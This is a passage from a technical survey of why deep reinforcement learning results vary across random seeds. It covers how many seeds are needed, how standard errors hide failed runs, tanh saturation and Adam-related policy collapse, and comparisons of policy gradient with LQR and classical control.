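The bonus also changed how some of the cars behaved. With it, 29% of episodes had no cost and almost no reward, compared with 5% without it. Most of the 29% came from two of the ten runs, whose controllers may have avoided collisions mainly by hardly driving. Seeds can therefore lead to different kinds of behaviour as well as different levels of performance, and a low collision rate means little unless the car also makes progress.

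Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) covered more tasks in *CRAX*, a benchmark for which they built a simulator that runs on graphics processors at up to about a million steps per second, making many repetitions practical. They trained seven safe-learning algorithms and ordinary PPO with 20 seeds on eight tasks, such as steering around hazards or walking under a low ceiling. They then calculated 95% confidence intervals for the average reward and average cost of each algorithm on each task. Averaged over all tasks and algorithms, half the width of the interval was about 90% of the mean with two seeds, 40% with three and 22% with five. On the hardest tasks it was still about 30% with 20 seeds, because some runs never learned a useful policy.

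Small samples could also make results look more precise than they were. On two tasks, reaching with a robot arm and pushing a block, the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20 because the first three runs happened to give similar results and later runs did not.

In their main comparison, Tomilin and colleagues judge safety by the average cost over ten seeds, again with a budget of 25. On the easiest navigation task, PPO-Lagrangian had an average cost of 24.9 and counted as safe, while FOCOPS, an algorithm that limits each policy update as TRPO does, had 25.1 and counted as unsafe. Algorithms of this kind push the average cost toward the budget rather than well below it. Unless the ten runs were almost identical, some of the PPO-Lagrangian controllers probably exceeded the budget. The average does not show how many did, and someone who deploys one of these controllers gets that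 controller's cost rather than the average.

As in 2017, the settings could matter more than the seeds. Changing PPO's clipping range from 0.3 to 0.1 raised the average reward of PPO-Lagrangian on the block-pushing task from 25 to 81 and hardly changed the cost. Each figure is an average of three seeds.

### Why standard errors hide failures

Many papers report an average score plus or minus its standard error. The standard error is the standard deviation of the scores divided by √n, where n is the number of runs. It describes how precisely the experiment estimates the average, so it shrinks toward zero as n grows, however much the runs differ.

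In an invented example modeled on the pendulum task, 30 of 100 runs score 0 and the other 70 score 800.

| Summary | Result |
|---|---|
| Average ± standard error | 560 ± 37 |
| Average ± standard deviation | 560 ± 367 |
| Interquartile mean | 720 |
| 5th to 95th percentile | 0 to 800 |

No run scored anywhere near 520 to 600, although the first line suggests that the method dependably scores in about that range. The standard deviation shows that the scores vary, but the range it gives, from 193 to 927, leaves out every failed run and extends beyond the best one. Tanaka and Mahmood found this problem in their pendulum results. Averaging learning curves point by point causes a similar distortion, because the average curve may follow a path that no run took. Tanaka and Mahmood recommend drawing all the curves and highlighting the runs at the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles.

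The interquartile mean discards the lowest and highest quarters of the scores and averages the rest. Agarwal and colleagues proposed it in 2021, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, together with a confidence interval, for comparing algorithms across many tasks without letting a few extreme runs decide the result. Discarding extreme runs is a drawback when judging reliability. In the example, it removes 25 of the 30 failures. If no more than a quarter of the runs had failed, the interquartile mean would be 800, the same as if none had failed. The paper also proposes plotting the share of runs that exceed each possible score, which reveals the failures when drawn for a single task.

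An experiment with few seeds may include no failures, even if the method sometimes fails. If a share p of all runs fails, the chance that n independent runs include no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a method that fails 30% of the time, that chance is 17% with five seeds (0.7⁵) and 3% with ten. The last column of the table gives the highest failure rate compatible, at 95% confidence, with seeing no failures.

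| Seeds | No failure seen if 30% fail | No failure seen if 10% fail | No failure seen if 1% fail | Failure rate not ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 17% | 59% | 95% | 45% |
| 10 | 3% | 35% | 90% | 26% |
| 20 | 0.1% | 12% | 82% | 14% |
| 100 | below 0.1% | below 0.1% | 37% | 3% |

### How many seeds are enough

The answer depends on whether the experimenter wants to compare averages or to find out how bad a run can be. Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, explain how to choose the number for a comparison of averages. To detect a true difference Δ between two algorithms whose scores both have standard deviation σ, with a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of success, each algorithm needs about

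n = 15.7 σ² / Δ²

runs. Halving the difference quadruples the number of runs. *What Broke & Why* applies the same calculation to language models, where σ was about 5 percentage points. A gain of 5 points then takes 16 seeds per method, and a gain of 2 points takes 99.

Control tasks can need more seeds. In the study by Tanaka and Mahmood, PPO's standard deviation averaged 11 percentage points over the 21 tasks. With that much variation, detecting a 5-point improvement on a single task would take about 79 seeds for each version of the algorithm. Islam and colleagues advised researchers in 2017 to average more than five runs, and Tomilin and colleagues settled on ten because their intervals narrowed only slowly after five. That many runs is enough to detect large differences, but too few to detect many of the small improvements that researchers would like to demonstrate.

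The formula also assumes that scores are roughly normal, and Colas and colleagues warn that violating a test's assumptions can make its stated error rates wrong. With three seeds per method, there are only 20 ways to split the six runs evenly between two methods, so an exact test that counts them cannot give a one-sided p-value below 0.05, however large the difference. This limit applies to the easiest MetaDrive setting, where the image bonus appeared to raise the catastrophe rate from 14% to 33%, even though the confidence interval excluded zero.

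Estimating how bad a run can be takes more seeds than comparing averages, because few runs fall in the tail. Even among 100 runs, the fifth-worst may correspond to anything from about the 2nd to the 10th percentile of all possible runs. With five runs, an estimate of the 5th percentile is little more than the worst score seen. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson et al., 2024) recommends tolerance intervals, which are ranges that contain a chosen share of all possible runs with a chosen level of confidence. These intervals show the uncertainty by widening when there are few runs. If the interval spans the worst to the best observed score, and nothing is assumed about the shape of the distribution, it takes 46 runs to be 95% confident that it covers at least 90% of all possible runs.

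## Controlled experiments: which causes can be removed

Repeated training shows how much results vary but not why. To test a suspected cause, an experimenter can remove it, train again with many seeds, and check whether the results vary less. The experimenter also has to check that average performance hasn't dropped, because a change that makes every run fail would reduce the variance too.

### Why some runs never start learning

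In *Is High Variance Unavoidable in RL?*, Bjorck, Gomes and Weinberger (2021) tested possible causes of failed runs one after another. They used DrQ-v2, a variant of DDPG that controls simulated robots from camera images. They picked the five tasks, out of 21 in the DeepMind Control Suite, whose scores varied most relative to the average. They trained 40 runs on each task for 1,000 episodes and tested every controller on ten episodes.

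In one task, a two-legged figure has to walk. Most runs learned to do this and reached similar scores, but several made no progress in the first 500 episodes, and most of those never recovered. The average score was 769 out of 1,000, with a standard deviation of 350. A failure rate of one in five would produce that average if successful runs scored about 960 and failed ones about zero.

Bjorck and colleagues tested whether some runs fail because of a bad starting point. For each task, they prepared ten combinations of initial network weights and initial data, which the program collects by acting at random. They started two runs from each combination and let all other random choices differ. If some starting points were bad, the two runs in a pair should have tended to fail together, but their scores were almost uncorrelated. With ten pairs per task, the experiment can rule out only a strong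 effect, because a correlation from ten pairs must exceed 0.63 to be statistically significant.

The tasks did not seem to demand unusual precision, because a trained policy's score fell gradually as the experimenters replaced more of its actions with random ones. To test whether poor image processing early in training caused the variance, they copied the image-processing layers from a successful run into new networks. Over ten seeds, the standard deviation of the walker's score was 429 with the copied layers, and 394 when those layers also learned more slowly, so good features did not prevent failures.

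The explanation came from looking inside the failed runs. The policy network computes a number u for each motor, and the program converts it into an action between −1 and 1:

a = tanh(u) + exploration noise

The slope of tanh at input u is 1 − tanh²(u), which equals 1 at u = 0, about 0.01 at u = 3 and 0.0002 at u = 5. DDPG's gradient contains this slope as a factor because the chain rule passes through tanh to reach the policy's parameters. In the failed runs, the average size of the actions stayed close to 1 throughout training, so the motors were pushing at almost full force in one direction or the other and the gradient had nearly vanished. Most of the successful runs also began this way but escaped.

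The Adam optimizer normally compensates for small gradients by rescaling them, but it cannot rescale a gradient of exactly zero. In 32-bit arithmetic, tanh(u) rounds to 1 once u exceeds about 9, which makes its computed gradient zero. That may be why some runs stayed stuck. They were still receiving rewards, and they were still exploring because the program adds noise after applying tanh.

Several changes keep u small. One adds a penalty proportional to u². Another, penultimate normalization, divides the last hidden layer's output vector by its length, so that u depends on a vector of fixed length. The table compares these changes with general-purpose ways of stabilizing training. The first row comes from the 40 original runs, and each of the other rows comes from ten seeds.

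| Change | Walker average | Walker standard deviation | Five-task average | Five-task standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 769 | 350 | 405 | 181 |
| Penalty on u² | 956 | 15 | 468 | 100 |
| Penultimate normalization, policy only | 957 | 8 | 478 | 84 |
| Penultimate normalization, policy and critic | 962 | 7 | 568 | 92 |
| Learning rate rises gradually at the start | 670 | 423 | 384 | 169 |
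| Limit on gradient length | 676 | 425 | 351 | 188 |
| Last layers start with 100 times smaller weights | 386 | 444 | 279 | 199 |

The changes that keep u small removed the walker's failures, while the last three did not. This is good evidence that saturation caused those failures. Normalizing the critic as well raised the five-task average further, and Bjorck and colleagues observed that the critic's predictions then fluctuated less during training.

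One experiment combined the penalty and both normalizations with self-supervised learning, which gives the image-processing layers an extra training signal early on without requiring rewards. With 40 seeds, the walker's standard deviation fell from 350 to 6 and its average rose to 964. Across the five tasks, the average standard deviation fell from 181 to 82.

The walker task accounts for more than two thirds of that drop. On the other four tasks, the standard deviation fell only from 139 to 101 on average, so saturation explains much less of their variation. The finger-turning task still had a standard deviation of 183.

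The combined changes more than halved the average standard deviation across all 21 tasks, although two tasks got lower scores. Much of the remaining spread came from tasks that rarely give a reward, where a safeguard that DrQ-v2 shares with SAC caused a problem. Both critics train on a target that uses the smaller of their two predictions. If one critic predicts only zeros and rewards are rare, nearly every target is zero, and the other critic learns to predict zeros too. Bjorck and colleagues instead used the average of the two predictions when training the critics, and extended self-supervised learning to the whole run. Over ten seeds, the standard deviation fell from 322 to 29 on a cart-pole task with rare rewards and from 284 to 24 on pendulum swing-up. Neither change alone was enough for both tasks. With both, the average standard deviation over the 21 tasks was less than a third of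 its original value.

The first set of changes may have caused part of the problem that the second set solved. The DrQ-v2 paper had reported standard deviations of only 60 and 36 on those two tasks, though with settings tuned for each task.

### The same normalization in PPO and SAC

DrQ-v2 computes its policy gradient through a critic, as DDPG does, so its gradient noise has different sources from that of REINFORCE. In the failed walker runs, the saturated tanh shrank both the signal and the noise in the gradient. Results varied between runs because some had almost no gradient, so the experiment is weak evidence about the effects of noisy REINFORCE gradients.

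Tanaka and Mahmood tested whether penultimate normalization also helps PPO and SAC, using the same 59 tasks as their larger study, with 100 seeds per task. They also tested layer normalization, which standardizes the values inside each layer, and the two methods combined. For each task, they compared the spread and median of the scores with those of the unmodified algorithm.

For PPO, normalization generally narrowed the spread or raised the median, most clearly when the two methods were combined. For SAC, the spread usually stayed the same or grew. These experiments used each algorithm's default settings, and normalized networks may need different ones. For example, raising the learning rate tenfold markedly improved scores on the two tasks where Bjorck and colleagues' changes had lowered them.

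The difference may be because SAC's entropy bonus already discourages the policy from pushing every action to its limit. Bjorck and colleagues cite earlier work in which saturation hampered SAC's exploration without that bonus. PPO has no such protection by default, but many PPO implementations do not pass the mean action through tanh. Normalization may therefore help PPO in another way, such as by limiting how much each update changes the policy. In Henderson and colleagues' experiments, the wide network failed on every seed, and its policy changed far more per update than the narrow network's.

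### Details of the code

Published descriptions of PPO leave out much of what its implementations do. In *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) listed nine additions in a standard implementation, including dividing rewards by a running estimate of the spread of returns, rescaling the initial weights layer by layer, and lowering the learning rate during training. They trained PPO and TRPO with and without such additions, using at least 80 runs for each average.

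They report averages with 95% confidence intervals. The figures in parentheses are estimated standard deviations between runs, calculated from those intervals by assuming 80 runs per case. Some high-variance cases had more runs, so their true standard deviations may be larger.

| Algorithm | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO without additions | 2,735 (600) | 2,142 (620) | 674 (90) |
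| PPO with additions | 3,292 (610) | 2,513 (550) | 806 (95) |
| TRPO without additions | 2,791 (370) | 2,043 (430) | 586 (45) |
| TRPO with additions | 3,050 (340) | 2,466 (380) | 1,030 (240) |

The added code details raised average performance in all six comparisons. The implied standard deviation changed by about a tenth or less in five of them and grew about fivefold in the other, TRPO on Humanoid. Code details can therefore explain why two implementations of the same algorithm perform differently, but these did little to reduce variation between runs of the same implementation.

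The additions also affected how far each update moved the policy, which PPO's clipping is supposed to control. On Humanoid, the divergence between successive policies tended to rise during training without the additions, but with them it peaked halfway and then fell. A version of PPO with tuned additions but no clipping scored about as well as standard PPO on Humanoid and somewhat worse on Hopper and Walker2d.

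Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues (2020) ran a much larger study, *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?*, training more than 250,000 controllers on five simulated locomotion tasks to compare over 50 implementation choices. They varied related choices together because, for instance, the best learning rate may depend on the batch size. The study is less informative about spread because each configuration had only three seeds and was scored by their median.

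The study uses the median of three runs to reduce the influence of unlucky seeds. If a configuration fails 30% of the time, there is a 78% chance that at least two of the three runs succeed, which makes the median look like a success. The study can therefore identify settings that typically work well, but not settings that rarely fail.

Its most surprising finding was that performance on Humanoid rose by 66% when the last layer of the policy network started with weights 100 times smaller, so that the first actions hardly depended on the state. But a setting that helps one algorithm can harm another. When Bjorck and colleagues made the same change in DrQ-v2, the walker's average score halved, as the last row of the earlier table shows, though the two experiments are not identical because they also shrank the critic's last layer.

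The effects of other choices depended on the task. Rescaling the critic's training targets was crucial on HalfCheetah and Humanoid but significantly hurt performance on Walker2d. Standardizing the measured states was crucial on every task except Hopper.

### Collapse late in training

Saturated walker runs failed from the start, but other runs learn well and then lose what they have learned. *Weight Clipping for Deep Continual and Reinforcement Learning* (2024) cites a 2023 finding by Dohare and colleagues that PPO can collapse if training continues long enough, which they explain partly through the behavior of the Adam optimizer.

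Adam keeps two running averages for every parameter, one of the gradient g and one of its square:

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

It then moves the parameter by η·m/√v, where η is the learning rate. (This leaves out a correction for the first few steps and a small constant that prevents division by zero.) The usual settings are β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999, so m reacts to a change within about ten updates, while v takes about a thousand.

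Suppose a parameter's gradient has been close to zero for a long time and then settles at a constant new value g. After k updates, the step length is

η(1 − 0.9ᵏ) / √(1 − 0.999ᵏ)

The first step is 3.2η, and steps grow to about 6.6η after 12 updates before slowly returning to η. The size of g cancels out, so even a small gradient can cause large steps if it is much larger than the gradients before it. Such shifts are likely in PPO. *Can Learned Optimization Make Reinforcement Learning Less Difficult?* (2024) points out that the states visited and the critic's targets change from one batch to the next, though they stay fixed within a batch.

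Setting β₁ and β₂ to the same value β fixes this. The step in the example is then η√(1 − βᵏ), which never exceeds η. The same limit holds for any sequence of gradients, because the square of a weighted average can't exceed the weighted average of the squares.

Shorter steps do not guarantee a stable policy. *Self-Driving Car Racing* (2024) reports that a PPO controller reached an average score of about 800 but became unstable after 600,000 steps. With both settings at 0.99, it passed 700 in fewer than 100,000 steps but collapsed very quickly. The paper suggests that the 0.99 value may have needed tuning.

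*Weight Clipping* tested a different restriction, a limit on the size of the network's weights. In several locomotion tasks, PPO's average score over 30 runs gradually declined with ordinary Adam but kept improving with clipping. The change in the policy per update grew with ordinary Adam and stayed small with clipping. The experiment shows that the collapse is avoidable on those tasks, but not how much the runs differed. A gradual decline in the average could come from a slow decline in all 30 runs or from sudden failures in a growing number of them.

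Other remedies reset all or part of Adam's stored state. One resets the optimizer between batches, but *Can Learned Optimization Make Reinforcement Learning Less Difficult?* says this may be too severe because it discards information that is still useful. *Adam on Local Time* (2024) proposes resetting only Adam's count of updates when the training data change.

Adam may be only part of the cause of policy collapse. In Han and Yang's small system, the policy also collapsed under Adam, but not when they gave the optimizer exact gradients. Adam's settings may therefore matter most when they turn an occasional sampling error into a large update.

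A network can also gradually lose the ability to fit new targets, which is called loss of plasticity. This matters in reinforcement learning because the targets change whenever the policy does. *No Representation, No Trust* (2024) connects this loss to collapse in PPO. It tracked the rank of the network's internal features, roughly the number of independent ways they distinguish one state from another. As the features deteriorated, PPO's clipping stopped working, performance collapsed, and the network had lost too much plasticity to recover.

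Clipping can fail in this way because it acts on one sample at a time. All states share the same network, so updates for other states can still push an action's probability further outside the band. The more alike the states' features are, the larger this effect is. In the study, adding a term to the training objective to keep the features from deteriorating made collapse less severe, which supports the proposed cause.

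*Training Stability under Adaptive Curricula* (2026) summarizes two later findings. Mayor and colleagues (2025) found that larger batches of independently collected experience often improve learning and help preserve plasticity. Beukman and colleagues (2026) traced some plateaus in PPO to sampled estimates of the training objective that no longer reflect the true objective. This mismatch resembles the one Ilyas and colleagues measured in 2018, and it can stop progress even in a network that can still learn.

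### Accepting only updates that seem to help

Several methods from 2026 aim to stabilize training directly. *Stabilizing Policy Gradient Methods via Reward Profiling*, by Ahmed, Bergou and colleagues, describes reward profiling, which runs a few test episodes with the policy before and after each update and keeps the better policy. It resembles the rejection test of Rahn and colleagues but compares average returns instead of the worst ones. A second version, Mixup, considers a policy with parameters between the old and new ones, and a third chooses the best of the old, new and intermediate policies.

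The theory says how many test episodes E this takes. If returns lie between 0 and B, and all T comparisons should be accurate to within ε with probability 1 − δ, then

E ≥ B² ln(2T/δ) / (2ε²)

is enough. An accepted update can then lower the true return by at most 2ε. For ten comparisons, 95% confidence and an accuracy of a tenth of the range, the formula gives 300 episodes. The main experiments used five. With five, the guarantee would allow a drop larger than the entire range of returns, so it has no force there. Ahmed and colleagues describe the formula as a worst-case bound and note that the variation they observed was much lower.

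The experiments covered DDPG, PPO and TRPO on eight tasks, with five seeds and 100,000 steps per run. The basic method, Lookback, lowered the standard deviation between seeds in 17 of the 24 combinations of task and algorithm, but the average return also fell in eight of those 17. Mixup lowered the standard deviation in eight combinations and the three-way choice lowered it in 12, so neither reduced the spread consistently.

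Five seeds are also too few to compare spreads. If returns are normally distributed, the standard deviations of two sets of five runs must differ by a factor of about 3.1 for the difference to be statistically significant. Only one of Lookback's reductions is that large, and it occurred with TRPO on a walking task over uneven ground, where the average return fell from 105 to −35. In a separate test with DDPG on Hopper, 50 to 100 test episodes per comparison worked better than 10, 20 or 200. With 10 or 20, noise often determined the result, and 200 slowed learning.

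### Giving rare successes more weight

Osband (2026), in *Delightful Policy Gradient*, changes how much each sampled action contributes to an update. The method multiplies the action's advantage A by its surprisal, −log π(a | s), and calls the product delight. It then multiplies the ordinary policy-gradient term by

w = 1 / (1 + e^(−delight))

An action that the policy chooses 1% of the time has a surprisal of 4.6. Its weight is 0.99 if its advantage is 1 and 0.01 if its advantage is −1. A rare success therefore counts almost fully, and a rare failure hardly counts. Common actions get weights near one half.

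Osband proves that, for a simple bandit with one correct action, this reduces the part of the gradient noise that points away from the true gradient. When the policy faces several situations, the average gradient direction also changes, giving more weight to situations the policy handles badly. This change in direction remains even with unlimited data, so better results alone do not show that less noise was responsible.

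The control experiments covered 28 tasks with three seeds each. The new method had the lowest average shortfall in reward over training and never ranked last among the methods compared. PPO, by contrast, failed to learn to make a simulated humanoid run. The main results are averages, and three seeds are too few to show whether the spread shrank.

Continuous actions also complicate the idea, because a probability density can exceed 1, which makes the surprisal negative. For a single action with Gaussian noise of σ = 0.1, this happens for about 90% of samples. The weights then favour bad outcomes over good ones, although the method is meant to do the opposite. Changing the units of the action changes how often this happens. Osband acknowledges the sensitivity to action scale and suggests standardizing delight when scales vary widely.

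### When a policy stops receiving information

*Zero Collapse* (Kumar, Areyan Viqueira and Greenwald, 2026) studies a simulated auction rather than a physical control problem. A program bids in five auctions per episode against an opponent who always bids 5. Bids above 5 win and cost money, while lower bids earn nothing. The best bids are just above 5, so a slightly inaccurate update can move the policy to bids that always lose. The same failure could occur wherever a policy can enter a region of constant reward.

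Every return is then zero, so every term in the gradient estimate of REINFORCE without a baseline is also zero. The policy could recover only if it happened to sample a winning bid, which becomes less likely as its bids fall.

When Kumar and colleagues limited the length of each update, REINFORCE stopped collapsing, and all three seeds kept a high reward at every setting tested, with or without a baseline. Using a smooth output function instead of one that could become completely flat also helped at suitable learning rates. Even with both changes, an actor-critic method still collapsed in two of three runs at one update size and in all three at a larger one.

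They examined the critic shortly before such a collapse, in a run without these changes. At the state they tested, bids just below 5 were worth about 10, but the critic valued them at about 0. Bids just above 5 were worth about 15, but the critic valued them at about −5. Smaller updates cannot correct this reversed ranking, because they still move the policy toward the worse bids.

Here the remedy mainly raised the average score. At several of the original settings, all three seeds had failed, so their final scores were already close together. With the remedy, all three succeeded. Three successes at one setting are still compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of up to 63%.

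### Is high variance inherent?

The walker experiment shows that high variance between runs is not inherent in every case. The 40 improved runs had a standard deviation of 6, even though they started from different weights, explored differently and learned from different data. If their scores were normally distributed, the 5th and 95th percentiles would be about 20 points apart on a scale of 1,000. That 2% spread is below the maximum of 5% in Tanaka and Mahmood's supervised-learning tests. A single score of zero among successful runs would have raised the standard deviation to about 150, so none of the 40 can have failed as runs did before the improvements.

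The failed walker runs, the collapsed auction policies and the networks that lost their plasticity all got stuck in a state where they could no longer learn enough to recover. The same happened to the bandit policies of Chung and colleagues that settled on an inferior action. Small random differences determined which runs got stuck, and getting stuck made those differences permanent. Removing the cause of getting stuck can make results more similar across runs without removing any randomness from training, and it usually raises average performance as well.

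Such traps do not account for all the variation. In Bjorck and colleagues' improved agent, the standard deviation was still 120 on one of the original five tasks and 183 on another. These experiments also do not isolate the contribution of gradient noise. A test that changed only the number of episodes per update could do that.

Remedies that help one algorithm often don't help another. Penultimate normalization helped DrQ-v2 and PPO but not SAC, small initial weights helped PPO but hurt DrQ-v2, and limiting the update length helped REINFORCE but not the actor-critic method. Bjorck and colleagues expect the right changes to depend on the algorithm. Their method for finding the cause is easier to reuse. It involves training many runs and comparing the gradients, actions and value predictions of the failed runs with those of the successful ones. This requires enough seeds for failures to appear.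 Even if none of 40 runs fail, the failure rate could still be as high as 7%, at 95% confidence.

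## Comparisons with classical control on problems with known solutions

In most benchmark tasks, nobody knows the best achievable score, so a low score could mean either that the learner is poor or that the task doesn't allow a much higher one. In *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning*, Mania, Guy and Recht (2018) reached 11,600 points with a simulated humanoid. This was the highest score they knew of, but they could not say how close it was to the maximum. A humanoid that stands still collects almost 5,000. LQR avoids this problem because a textbook calculation gives the best controller.

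### How LQR gives the best controller

With a random disturbance e added, the linear dynamics are s′ = A s + B a + e, and each step costs sᵀQs + aᵀRa. The matrix Q sets the penalty for deviations from zero, and R sets the price of control effort. Over an unlimited number of steps, the best controller is a = K s, with

K = −(R + BᵀMB)⁻¹ BᵀMA

where M solves the Riccati equation

M = Q + AᵀMA − AᵀMB (R + BᵀMB)⁻¹ BᵀMA

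A program can start with M = Q and keep substituting M into the right-hand side until M stops changing. The calculation uses no random numbers, so it gives the same controller every time. A controller stabilizes the system if every eigenvalue of A + BK has absolute value below 1.

Recht (2018), in *A Tour of Reinforcement Learning*, argues that if a complicated method fails on a problem as simple as the linear quadratic regulator, the method has a flaw. To make the test fair, he hid the dynamics matrices A and B from every method. The classical method for unknown dynamics, nominal control, applies random actions, estimates A and B by least squares, and solves the Riccati equation as if the estimates were exact.

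### Recht's experiments

Recht's first system was a mass that a controller pushes along a line toward a target, in episodes of ten steps. Nominal control estimated the dynamics to three digits from one episode and produced a nearly optimal controller. Policy gradient had to find only the two entries of K, but over ten seeds it needed thousands of times as many samples. It converged only after Recht added the Adam optimizer and a baseline, the average of earlier returns.

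Recht's blog post *Updates on Policy Gradients* gives more detail on the tuning. Neither Recht nor Pavel Christof, the reader who suggested Adam, could get ordinary gradient steps to converge. With Adam, policy gradient came close to the performance of random search, which perturbs the controller's parameters instead of its actions. Both still did worse than sampling controllers uniformly at random.

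The second system was a toy data center with three server racks, each with its own cooling:

| | Rack 1 | Rack 2 | Rack 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next temperature of rack 1 | 1.01 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Next temperature of rack 2 | 0.01 | 1.01 | 0.01 |
| Next temperature of rack 3 | 0 | 0.01 | 1.01 |

These numbers form the matrix A, and B is the identity. Without cooling, the fastest-growing pattern of temperatures increases by 2.4% per step and doubles in about 29 steps. Recht penalized cooling heavily (Q = I, R = 1000 I), so the best controller uses it sparingly.

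He tuned Adam for this system and then changed only the random seed, and policy gradient performed worse. This informal test shows that settings chosen with one seed may not work as well with another, but it does not measure how much runs vary in general.

Recht also checked whether the learned controllers stabilized the system, and many of those found by random search did not. The model-free methods, which do not estimate the dynamics, were still far from optimal with ten times as much data as the model-based tests used.

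Nominal control often failed to stabilize the system too, because a small error in the estimated model can make the controller too weak. Suppose a single rack's temperature deviation follows s′ = 1.01 s + a. The best controller removes about 4.2% of the deviation at each step. If 1.01 is estimated as 0.95, the rack appears to cool by itself, and solving the Riccati equation gives a controller that removes only 0.9%. With that controller, the true deviation grows by 0.1% per step. Classical design from an estimated model therefore also varies from run to run, because different data give different controllers.

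In robust control, the engineer estimates how wrong the model could be, then chooses a controller that stabilizes every system within that margin. Stability is guaranteed if the true system is within the margin. Recht found that this greatly improved reliability on the three racks and took less than a second to compute on a laptop. An engineer can't bound model error this way with REINFORCE because it doesn't use a model of the system.

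### Random search with a hundred seeds

Mania and colleagues tested a method that uses a linear policy, a = K s, with no neural network and no random actions. At each update, the program draws several random perturbations δ of the matrix K and runs one episode with K + νδ and one with K − νδ, where ν sets the size of the perturbation. It then moves K along each δ in proportion to the difference between the two returns. Refinements included standardizing the measured states and dividing each update by the standard deviation of the returns.

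Trained with 100 seeds on each of six simulated locomotion tasks, this method succeeded in about 70% of runs on five of the tasks but only 20% on Walker2d. On the humanoid task, a quarter of the runs reached 6,000 points within 13 minutes and half within 21 minutes, but a quarter took more than 45 minutes. Some slow runs produced odd gaits, such as hopping on one leg or walking backwards.

The low success rate on Walker2d would have been hard to predict from a few runs. Mania and colleagues chose the settings using three seeds, and with those seeds the method reached its target score after an average of 24,000 episodes.

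So run-to-run variation can occur without a neural network or exploration noise in the actions. Recht suggested that all model-free methods would show such high variability. But Bjorck and colleagues later almost eliminated the variation on a walking task with a model-free algorithm, so the claim does not hold in general.

On the three-rack system, random search found nearly optimal controllers, but nominal control needed orders of magnitude less data across 100 trials. Mania and colleagues expected policy gradient to struggle there as well. The temperatures grow so slowly that the instability is hardly visible in a short episode (the fastest pattern grows by only 27% in ten steps), while longer episodes make the gradient estimate noisier.

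### How much data a model saves

Each step of an episode provides one equation about the dynamics for each state variable. REINFORCE does not use these equations and learns only from returns.

Tu and Recht (2018), in *The Gap Between Model-Based and Model-Free Methods on the Linear Quadratic Regulator*, calculated the size of this disadvantage for stable systems in which control effort is not penalized and the best action cancels the predictable part of the next state. They proved that policy gradient converges to the best controller for these systems. The table shows how the average excess cost over the best controller depends on the number of state variables n, actions d, steps per episode T and training episodes N. The last column compares the number of episodes needed for the same accuracy when n = 10, d = 5 and T = 100, ignoring constant factors.

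| Method | Average excess cost | Episodes needed, relative to model-based |
|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE, effectively no baseline | T² d n³ / N | 1,000,000 |
| REINFORCE, exact value function as baseline | T d n² / N | 1,000 |
| REINFORCE, exact advantages | d² n / N | 5 |
| Nominal control | d n / N | 1 |

The three versions of REINFORCE differ only in the noise of their gradient estimates, so noise accounts for most of the gap in this example. The setup favors policy gradient, because a real program would have to learn the value function or the advantages from data. Tu and Recht also proved that no method in their setting can improve on nominal control's dependence on n and d.

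These formulas describe averages in the limit of many episodes, for one choice of step sizes. Since excess cost cannot be negative, at most a tenth of runs can have an excess cost ten times the average or more. But the episodes are finite and the systems are stable without control, so the result does not cover the failures to stabilize that Recht saw.

### A proof that policy gradient can find the optimum

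Fazel, Ge and colleagues (2018) proved in *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods for the Linear Quadratic Regulator* that gradient descent reaches the best LQR controller. This is surprising because the problem is not convex. Two controllers can both stabilize a system while their average does not.

The proof relies on a property called gradient domination. If C(K) is the cost of a controller and K* is the best one, then

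C(K) − C(K*) ≤ λ ‖∇C(K)‖²

for some constant λ that depends on the system. A controller with a small gradient must therefore be nearly optimal, and gradient descent cannot get stuck at a bad one. In the earlier one-step example, the excess cost is F² and the gradient has length 2|F|, so the inequality holds with λ = 1/4.

The theorem requires a starting controller that already stabilizes the system, and starting states that vary in every direction. With exact gradients and a small enough step size, the excess cost then shrinks by at least a constant factor per step. Under a second theorem, which covers gradients estimated from simulated episodes, the number and length of the episodes need to grow only polynomially with quantities such as the cost of the starting controller and the desired accuracy.

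This does not contradict Recht's results. A polynomial number of episodes can still be very large, and Tu and Recht point out that the bounds are not explicit enough to compare with theirs. The second theorem also applies to a different estimator, which perturbs the controller's parameters as random search does, and to systems whose only randomness is in the starting state. Its guarantee holds with probability above 1 − e⁻ⁿ for n state variables, so with three variables it can still fail up to 5% of the time.

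The requirement for a stabilizing start matters most for the three racks. Without cooling, their infinite-horizon cost is infinite, so the theorem does not cover a program that starts from K = 0. Finding a first stabilizing controller is a large part of the difficulty. Even from a stabilizing controller, the cost rises steeply near the boundary of stability, and a noisy update that is too large can cross that boundary.

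The theorem also helps explain variation between seeds. Under its conditions, exact gradients lead to the optimal cost from every stabilizing start. If runs on such a problem still end with different costs, the differences must come from sampling error, unsuitable step sizes or too little training, not from local optima. A neural-network controller for a walking robot has no guarantee of reaching the optimal cost.

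*Globally Optimal Policy Gradient Algorithms for Reinforcement Learning with PID Control Policies* (Sharma, Suttle and Sivaranjani) extends this kind of guarantee to PID controllers, which make up over 90% of industrial controllers. A PID controller adds three terms, proportional to the current error, the accumulated past error and the error's rate of change. The paper's model-free method tunes the first two terms with a REINFORCE-style estimate and provably comes close to the best setting. The proof holds only if the exploration noise σ is small enough, but plain REINFORCE estimates get noisier as σ shrinks, so the guarantee may require many episodes. In the paper's experiments, the method remained stable over a wide range of σ.

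### Cart-pole and quadrotor benchmarks

The cart and pole form a nonlinear system, but engineers know its equations of motion and can apply LQR to a linear approximation near the upright position. *safe-control-gym* (Yuan, Hall and colleagues, 2021) compared classical and learned controllers on this task and on path following with a planar quadrotor.

One of Yuan and colleagues' controllers uses model predictive control (MPC). At every step, MPC uses a model to plan a short sequence of actions, applies the first one, and plans again from the new state. They gave the controller a model whose physical parameters were 150% too high and let it learn corrections from data.

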